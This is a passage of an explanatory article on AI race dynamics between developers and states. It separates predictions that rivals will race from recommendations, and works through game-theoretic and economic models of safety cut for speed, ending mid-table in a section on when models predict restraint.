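# Predictions that AI developers will race, and the policies drawn from them

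## What is the difference between predicting a race and recommending one?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build more capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does. The companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. The countries are usually the United States and China. Accounts of the race often describe its goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Many writers on AI policy predict that the competitors will go as fast as they can and let safety work suffer. Some conclude that their own side should speed up. Others start from much the same prediction but conclude that developers should pause (stop some or all frontier development for a time) or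 that the competitors should agree to slow down together.

Much of this debate comes down to two statements, "our rivals will not slow down" and "so we should not slow down". The first is a descriptive claim about what developers do, will do, or would do under stated conditions, and the second is a normative claim about what someone ought to do. People tend to say them together, as if the second followed automatically from the first.

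In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* described several AI chief executives making the same call. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, relayed Johnson's remark from Reuters, along with the view of Chinese experts that both camps shared the aim of containing China. That reading is hostile and comes from an interested party, but competition with China did figure in both arguments, even though Amodei called for a slowdown and Johnson argued against a moratorium.

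### Four claims in one word

"There is an AI race" can mean only that AI developers compete. They want the same customers, researchers and chips, and each watches what the others release. Competition alone doesn't show that developers neglect safety, any more than it shows that airlines do.

A speaker may mean something stronger, that developers cut safety because they compete. This is racing in the strict sense, which means developing capabilities faster, or with less safety work, than one would choose to without a rival. A company that hurries because it expects large profits, or because its staff think the technology will cure diseases, would hurry even without a rival, but from outside it may look just like a company that is racing. To show that a company is racing, one needs some idea of what it would have done without a rival.

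Another claim is that the others would carry on if one developer or country slowed down. Evidence that a rival is moving quickly today only weakly supports this rival-response claim, because the rival has not yet faced a competitor that slowed down.

Last, people can use "race" to give advice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is worded as a statement about consequences, though few listeners will have missed the implied instruction. The paper also quotes an explicit recommendation from 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a government programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

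People who define "race" differently can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a race exists. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an actor as racing only if its decisions about frontier AI aim primarily at reaching AGI before others do. In July 2025, the paper judged that the world was not in a race to AGI by this definition, because governments were putting relatively little money into cutting-edge systems, talented people still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download and run. All of this is compatible with a race in the sense of fierce commercial competition. The paper also separates prediction from advice, listing *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as predicting an American-Chinese race without endorsing one.

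CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for language that framed AI as a competition between governments or companies. Its researchers then classified whether each writer or speaker used the frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change in it, or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, but the share of articles that motivated or criticised was growing. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Three outlets are a narrow sample, and the period ends well before today's systems, but the classification is still useful because it shows how easily writers can go from reporting to urging action with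 the same phrase.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, warned in 2023 that once people assume AI development is a race, they have little room left to question the race itself or to ask whether winning it in this particular way would be good for everyone. The metaphor also implies a finish line, which AI may not have.

### Companies and states

The argument that "our rivals will not slow down" depends on whether the rivals are companies or countries. A government can set one rule for every company on its territory, so that no company loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying. No authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China. They would have to reach an agreement that each could verify, or put pressure on each other.

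The consequences of losing differ too. A company that comes second loses customers, and perhaps its independence. A state that comes second may fear something far worse, namely that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

Speakers often switch between competition among companies and competition among countries in the middle of an argument. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who warned the US Senate in 2023 that regulation might "slow down American industry" and let China or somebody else progress faster. The rules under discussion would have applied to companies, but the objection was about competition between countries. It may be a good objection, but it depends on a claim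 about Chinese developers that evidence of competition between American companies cannot establish.

### What Hume's point does and does not rule out

David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from statements with "is" to statements with "ought" without remarking on the change. He found this step "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took him to mean that no "ought" follows validly from premises that contain only "is". Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, adopted this as a thesis of logic and called it Hume's Law.

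Other interpreters think Hume made a weaker claim. Some read him as denying only that strict demonstration could reveal moral properties, and leaving open whether moral conclusions might follow from good probable arguments. Others read him as saying that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire moral ideas, but can then reason from facts to particular moral conclusions, as Hume himself often did.

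People can make AI policy before this dispute is settled. The prediction that rivals will not slow down gives people a reason to act only if they also hold some view about which outcomes are better. Someone who was indifferent between a safe future and a ruined one could accept the prediction and do nothing. People can argue from a forecast to a policy without breaking Hume's Law if they state the evaluative premise, so that others can examine it.

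Arguments about AI races usually lack more than an evaluative premise. Most of the missing premises are factual claims that nobody has stated or supported.

### The linking premises

A linking premise is a further claim that connects a prediction to a recommendation. It can be about rivals' responses, risks, feasible options or values.

Most arguments begin with a prediction, usually a strong one, about how the rival will respond. Mateusz writes that advocates of racing sometimes defend it even if it provokes China, but more commonly say that China would race whatever the United States did. A rival could also be willing to continue but unable to keep up the same speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow.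 If those figures are roughly right, an American slowdown may slow China's progress even if China intends to keep racing.

The next question is how speed affects risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the natural assumption that haste makes disaster more likely. They argue that fierce competition draws labour away from safety and towards capabilities, so less safety work is done by the time each level of capability arrives. They also present the opposing argument that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend, may depend on having powerful systems to study and, later, on having such systems help with the research. If so, slowing the frontier would also slow safety work and bring little benefit.

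Whether to recommend racing depends on what else is feasible, and "race or lose" leaves out some options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two others, cooperating with the rival and deterring it by threatening sabotage. "Slowing down" can also mean different policies. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on what a company may use, such as computing power, from a rule that lets it keep building but makes it hold back new models for longer testing. The testing rule need not slow the growth of capabilities at all.

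The remaining premise concerns how bad it would be if the rival won. That depends partly on facts, such as whether a winner could dominate everyone else, and partly on a value judgment about whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. If morality counts everyone's interests, the second claim requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world. Mateusz also treats it as a separate thesis that gaining a decisive strategic advantage first would be good for the United States. The other theses in that analysis are that AI could provide such an advantage, that the United States could gain it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying remains its best bet even after rivals react. Mateusz finds that people mostly argue about the last of these and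 leave the rest as background.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Arithmetic shows how much these premises decide. Every number in what follows is invented, and none is an estimate of anything.

Two sides, home and rival, each choose to race or to go slowly. The risk of a disaster that ruins both is 50% if both race, 30% if only one does, and 10% if both go slowly. If there is no disaster, a side that races alone always wins, and sides moving at the same speed each win half the time. The home side values its own safe win at 100, disaster at 0, and a safe win for the rival at *v*, which measures how tolerable a world led by the rival would be. The home side's score for each pair of choices is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of the win.

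| Home side | Rival | Risk of disaster | Home score if *v* = 40 | Home score if *v* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 50% | 35 | 40 |
| Goes slowly | Races | 30% | 28 | 42 |
| Races | Goes slowly | 30% | 70 | 70 |
| Goes slowly | Goes slowly | 10% | 63 | 72 |

If the rival will race regardless and *v* is 40, the home side does better by racing too. Racing gives it a 50% chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of 100 or 40, for an expected value of 0.5 × 70 = 35. If it goes slowly, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 70%, but the rival is certain to win, so the expected value is 0.7 × 40 = 28.

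If *v* is 60 and the prediction stays the same, racing scores 0.5 × 80 = 40 and going slowly scores 0.7 × 60 = 42. The home side now does better to go slowly and let a reckless rival win, because the rival's victory is no longer bad enough to justify the extra danger of a contest. The better choice switches from racing to going slowly when *v* reaches a little under 56.

In the third case, *v* is 40 again and the rival copies whatever the home side does. Racing then leads to both sides racing, which is worth 35, while going slowly leads to both going slowly, which is worth 63. In all three cases, an observer today sees the rival racing.

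Changing only the assumption about risk can reverse the result. If the rival races regardless and *v* stays at 40, but the risk with a single racer is 10% instead of 30%, going slowly scores 36 and racing scores 35.

The better policy also depends on how likely the rival is to copy the home side. Suppose the risks are the original ones, *v* is 40, and the home side thinks the rival will either copy it or race regardless. Going slowly is the better bet if the chance of copying exceeds one in five. So even if a forecaster were justifiably 75% confident that the rival would never slow down, slowing down would still be the better policy on these numbers.

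### Three terms from game theory

The example so far takes the rival's behavior as fixed, but in game theory the rival also makes choices. The theory's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

Suppose the rival has the same values as the home side: 100 for its own win, 40 for the other's, and 0 for disaster. Each side then scores 70 for racing alone, 63 if both go slowly, 35 if both race, and 28 for going slowly alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here defecting means racing, and the only equilibrium is for both to race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues play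 it a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

A small change in the premises produces a different game. If *v* is set at 50 for both sides and the risk when both go slowly is cut from 10% to 5%, going slowly together scores 71.25 and racing alone scores 70, so neither side gains by racing alone. But if the other side races, racing (37.5) still beats going slowly (35). This is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect otherwise. It has two equilibria, both slow and both racing. Both sides prefer the slow one but may not reach it, because on these numbers each should go slowly only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

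Whether a prediction about the rival matters therefore depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, where neither choice affects the other, the prediction makes no difference because racing scores higher whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, the prediction determines which choice is better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue partly by changing the payoffs they ascribe to advocates of racing. Those payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. Their arguments about catastrophic risk lower mutual racing from 2 to 1, which makes the race worse but gives neither side a reason to leave it, since restraint against a racing opponent still scores 0. The incentive to break away from mutual restraint disappears only when they lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate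 the loser. Even then, racing never scores less than restraint, and it scores more against a racing opponent. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. They think no country is in that position, and their case rests mainly on the claim that one side's conduct changes the other's.

That claim needs its own support, and so does the assumption in the worked example that the rival copies the home side. If the rival's values mirror the home side's and *v* is 40, a rival that sees the home side slow down gets 63 by slowing down too and 70 by racing on, so in a single encounter a self-interested rival would race on. Hume described the same problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither expects a neighbour who has already been helped to return it, so they work alone and both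 lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this problem disappears in a stag hunt played in turns, because the second hunter gains by following the first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the second player needs some other reason to follow, such as an enforceable agreement or further rounds in which the first player can retaliate.

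## Why do formal models predict that developers will cut safety to win?

A self-interested developer may keep racing even after its rival slows down. Several economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how much safety a developer would give up to win. In these models, each developer chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, the developers are usually less careful than they would all like to be.

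The method comes from economics. In a patent race, firms spend money on research, the first to make the discovery gets the patent, and the rest have little to show for their spending. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, traces models of AI races back to work on patent races by Loury in 1979, Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, and others. The AI versions add the risk of a disaster that can ruin even careful developers.

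### A race between *n* teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later authors most often cite as their starting point. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

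The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if they range only up to 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful one.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. A team that values a rival's safe win at 0.4 has an enmity of 0.6.

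Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team shave a tiny amount *ε* off its safety. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because an AI built at safety level *s* is worth *s* to its owner and *s*(1 − *e*) to everyone else. So the cut brings a gain of *ε* × *se*/*μ*. It also has a cost. The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI would now be riskier by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Nobody wants to change course when the gain equals the cost, which gives

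*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team's own caution is less likely to matter. Cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by the same amount. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, safety is complete when there are two teams and falls to 0.4 when there are five.

Next, let each team know its own capability *x* but nobody else's. Strong teams can now afford to be careful and weak ones are tempted to gamble. The same comparison of gain and cost gives *s*(*x*) × *e*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger rivals also take more care, which bunches the scores together, so a small cut in safety overtakes more of them. A straight line solves the equation:

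*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

Finally, let every team know every capability. The strongest team always wins, and the only thing that can make it cut safety is the runner-up. Call the gap between the two Δ. To draw level with a leader at safety *s*, the runner-up would have to drop to *s* − Δ. Winning at that level is worth *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up is indifferent when the two are equal, so the leader can safely choose

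*s* = Δ/*e*, with the same ceiling.

The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all the winners that chance could produce. With private information, the risk is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when *μ* is at most *en* − *e* + 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 1 − 4/6, or one in three.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
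|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Private and public knowledge raise the risk in different ways. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, and since the strongest team wins, such a team can win only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong they both are. Public knowledge is still safer than private knowledge in the third row, because at low enmity the leader needs only a small lead to stay careful.

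Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. With private information, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the formulas give a risk of about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in this version, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

Much of this prediction depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that the first AI settles everything, that skimping on safety makes a team faster, and that only the winner's precautions matter. They also assumed some enmity between teams. When enmity is zero (*e* = 0), every team chooses complete safety, however many rivals it has, so competition alone doesn't produce the race. They derived how far safety falls under these four assumptions.

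Some of their advice follows from the formulas. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, so they suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Fewer teams usually reduce it, so they suggest mergers. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little. But their suggestion that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium goes beyond the model, since its teams choose once and separately and cannot make agreements. They also suggest that teams keep their knowledge secret in some situations, though they acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

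### When regulation helps and when it hurts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds and lets developers copy each other's successful strategies. Each of two developers needs *W* steps to reach supremacy in some area of AI. Each round brings in a benefit *b* from intermediate products, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1 (*s* stood for safety earlier).

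The unsafe developer runs two risks. It may be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. It may also suffer a setback, with probability *p*, and lose everything it has gained. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers of these types, in which developers tend to imitate the highest earners, and recorded which behaviour prevailed in the long run.

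When the prize is close, it matters far more than the earnings along the way. Payoffs here are in units of *B*/*W*, the prize spread over the rounds. Two safe developers share the prize and earn ½ each. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner, so each earns *s*/2 if it avoids a setback, or (1 − *p*) × *s*/2 on average. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

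Which behaviour spreads is a separate question, because an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize. Against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, safe behaviour earns in proportion to ½ + 0, and unsafe behaviour in proportion to (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2). Safe behaviour therefore spreads only under the stricter condition that *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers become safe without a rule, so a rule would add little. Between the thresholds, developers become unsafe even though each would earn more if all were safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Below 0.33, the group as a whole earns most by being unsafe, and Han and colleagues argue that enforcing safety would do harm.

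In the middle zone, the type of game depends on *p*. At *p* = 0.6, it is a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer earns 0.6 by being unsafe against a safe opponent, 0.5 if both are safe, 0.3 if both are unsafe, and nothing if only it is safe. At *p* = 0.7, being unsafe against a safe opponent earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 for mutual safety, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Imitation still leads the population to the unsafe outcome, because the first developers to try safety earn nothing when they meet unsafe ones.

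The advice changes when the prize is far off, because earnings in each round then matter most. Safe behaviour spreads easily, sometimes too easily by Han and colleagues' standard. In their main example, where *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. If nobody is checking, two unsafe developers earn 2 × (1 − *p*) each, which is more than 1 whenever the risk *p* is below 50%. For some risks below 50%, Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring and more risk-taking.

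Welfare in these models is the developers' average payoff, and a setback means that developers lose their winnings. Han and colleagues report that their results for the short race also hold when the participants share the setback, but harm to anyone outside the race doesn't count. With the speeds above, the range of risk in which safety rules do harm extends up to a one-in-three chance of losing everything. That might be a sensible gamble for a start-up with a new app, but the same calculation gives no reason to oppose regulation of a technology that could kill bystanders.

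Han and colleagues say regulators should first find out how near the prize is and how large the risk is. Both are among the things people in AI policy disagree about most. When the prize is near, deciding whether to regulate becomes a little easier if there are more than two developers. Regulation then helps under a wider range of conditions, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who will win.

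In that version every developer competes with every other on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran a simpler form of the game on networks, where each developer plays against and imitates only its neighbours. Little changed on a regular grid, but unsafe behaviour in the short race became much less common on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. Some need for regulation remained even there.

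Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some of the best-connected developers, or hubs, permanently safe. In the long race, converting the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks. This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential companies. But the result depends on letting a hub add up its winnings from all its contests, which makes it rich and therefore widely imitated. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of neighbours, most of the benefit disappeared. Their populations also had between 100 and 1,024 members that copied one another, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and these employ people to plan strategy.

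### Racing at a loss

In Han's game, enough danger makes developers careful. But Tan claims in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) that when a disaster would hit everyone, its size makes no difference to the race.

Tan starts from the theory of real options, which holds that keeping open the chance to invest has value. A firm that can't undo an investment has a reason to wait until it knows more, especially if it could lose a lot from a mistake. Competition weakens that reason because a rival may invest first. But economists have found cases where both competitors wait. Tan cites 2002 work by Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both firms to leave a discovery unused, like marathon runners who pace each other and delay the sprint.

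AGI is different, Tan argues, because waiting doesn't protect anyone from a rival's mistake. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each side loses *D*. In the simplest version the second side gets nothing from a safe AGI. The two payoffs are

- for the side that deploys first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*;
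- for the other side: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Being first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, whatever the value of *D*.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let *V* be 20, *π* 0.8, *I* 8 and *D* 100. The first side gets 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the other gets −20. Deploying AGI is a losing proposition, but having the rival deploy it is worse. With these figures, being first beats being second once *V* passes 10, while deployment is worth more than nothing only once *V* passes 35. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper one moves to 260, so a worse disaster makes the region wider. (Some of the algebra in Tan's proofs contains slips, but this result stands.)

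Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a developer thinks it has a 0.8 chance of building a safe AGI and its rival has a 0.7 chance, being first is worth an extra 0.1 × *D* to it, or 10 with the original numbers. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would rather be first even if AGI itself were worth nothing. In this version *D* does matter, and a larger *D* speeds up the race.

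Tan discusses options but does not calculate the value of the option to wait, leaving that for future research. The paper describes *V* as fluctuating randomly over time, but Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment.

### Would a voluntary pause fail?

Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. The model doesn't show this, because it has no payoff for the case in which neither side deploys, which is the outcome a pause is meant to produce. The only payoffs are for being first and being second, and being second means that the rival has already deployed.

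Suppose each side gets 0 if neither deploys. With the original numbers, a side that trusts its rival to wait will also wait, because 0 is better than the −12 it would get by deploying. A side that expects its rival to deploy would rather deploy first and get −12 than wait and get −20. The two sides are therefore playing a stag hunt inside the suicide region, and a pause could hold if each believed the other would keep to it.

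How much the two sides would have to trust each other depends on *D*. A side that waits, and thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, expects to get −20*q*, which is better than −12 as long as *q* is below 0.6. When *D* is 1,000, the comparison is between −200*q* and −192, so waiting is better unless the side is more than 96% sure that its rival will deploy. A worse disaster now makes restraint easier, which is the reverse of what Tan concludes. A smaller accident could also slow the race somewhat, by persuading both sides that *D* is larger than they had thought, though Tan argues that such warning shots would have little effect by themselves.

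Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. In the nuclear case, Tan gives the side that waits a payoff of about zero, meaning that it survives, and finds that a more destructive war does deter a first strike. In the AGI case, Tan gives the side that waits the payoff it would get if its rival went ahead. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This assumes the rival-response claim. In a 2025 RAND model, Abraham, Kavner and Moon leave the rival's choice open and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. Similarly, high risk rules out perpetual racing in a model by Fudenberg and Koh that Gan summarises.

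Tan's scepticism is better supported at higher values of *V*. Above 35, deploying first is worth more than 0, so each side would be tempted to break a pause even if it trusted the other. But their combined payoff from deployment stays negative until *V* reaches 60, because the disaster would hit them both. Between 35 and 60, they face something like a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone wouldn't keep them from deploying. However, that range lies above the suicide region.

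Secrecy could undermine a pause at any value of *V*, since a side that can't see what its rival is doing has little reason to trust it. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would help. If each side could confirm that the other was far from being able to deploy, both could safely wait, although Tan expects a sprint once one of them gets close.

Tan recommends changing the payoffs instead of relying on voluntary pauses. One way is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a large deposit. The deposit would have to be 2*D*, twice one side's loss from the disaster, to fully align a race with the common interest, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much. The other way is to promise the loser a share of the winnings, about 42% with the original numbers.

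Both proposals need somebody to enforce them. Tan's players are sovereign states, so no regulator could hold their deposits. Tan describes the sharing of winnings as a treaty that would require the winner to give up part of its gains after achieving what Tan calls absolute domination. A country that couldn't trust its rival to keep a pause would have no obvious reason to trust it to share its gains.

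### Splitting an industry among more firms

In another model, firms race at an expected loss and can also respond to one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, assumes that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

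They then divide the same total industry resources among more firms. Each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, she said, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

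Tan's disaster term cancels for the same reason, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that restraint can still help. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This response is a result of the model, whereas Tan assumes the opposite one. Making the commitment convincing is hard, because rivals have no reason to slow down if a company can quietly drop what it announced.

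In their model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because the firms have enough for both speed and safety work. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Dziuda and coauthors also see merit in a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. They say these policies can help in some environments. The case for consolidation also depends on an assumption about what a concentrated industry would do with its power.

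The fixed pool of resources is also a strong assumption. A newcomer often brings its own investors and buys its own chips, so its arrival doesn't just divide existing resources into smaller shares. The assumption fits a merger between two established companies better.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in competition, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be fairly careful. Recklessness is highest with two rivals and falls as more join.

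Polborn's result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' mainly because of whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's can. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so its carelessness probably won't cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, the least careful player sets the risk for everybody, whether it wins or loses. A player that loosens its restrictions more than the others do faces the full added danger however many rivals it has, and its small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are many.

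The effect of adding a rival also depends on how much the players value winning. Polborn counts a catastrophe as −1, losing as 0 and winning as some positive amount, and shows that only the player who most wants to win affects how reckless everyone becomes. By Polborn's formula, going from two rivals to three reduces the pressure to cut safety only if that player would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, a third rival increases the pressure. If a small technical edge almost guarantees victory, all players drop all restrictions, even for a trivial prize.

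It is also unsettled whether competition makes developers hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. When moving first brings an advantage, competitors may deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a firm can also learn from its rivals' experiments, so it may wait and let them take the risk.

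## When do formal models predict restraint?

In most of the models so far, developers choose once and cannot react to one another. Real companies watch their rivals and can change speed from month to month. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can do this. They found that two profit-seeking firms may hold back without a government making them, provided the danger is large enough compared with the profits from going faster. But over a range of danger levels, the same firms may also race.

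### Two firms and a safety line

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety level. Once it exceeds that level, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match, so in this model it means staying at the safety level as both capability and safety advance at speed *g*.

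A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if they advance together, at *α* − *β* if both race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace.

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant *λ* everywhere past the line, and the firms start level on it, each earning 1 a year. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and the risk of disaster works like extra discounting. Each firm is then worth

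- 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) if both race forever;
- 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace forever.

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is the profit growth each firm forgoes when both pace.

As an invented example, suppose *α* − *β* is 0.1, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.15, with time in years. Pacing is then worth 1/0.10, or 10. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard rate is 0.02 and 7.7 if it is 0.08. The two are worth the same at a hazard rate of 0.05.

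A hazard of 2% a year is low relative to the firms' profits, but over 30 years of racing it adds up to a 45% chance of disaster. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses.

### Two outcomes at the same level of danger

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can all prefer mutual restraint and still fail to achieve it, so comparing joint payoffs isn't enough to predict what the firms will do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria in which each firm's plan depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety line. They found three ranges when the hazard is constant.

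| Hazard rate *λ* | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
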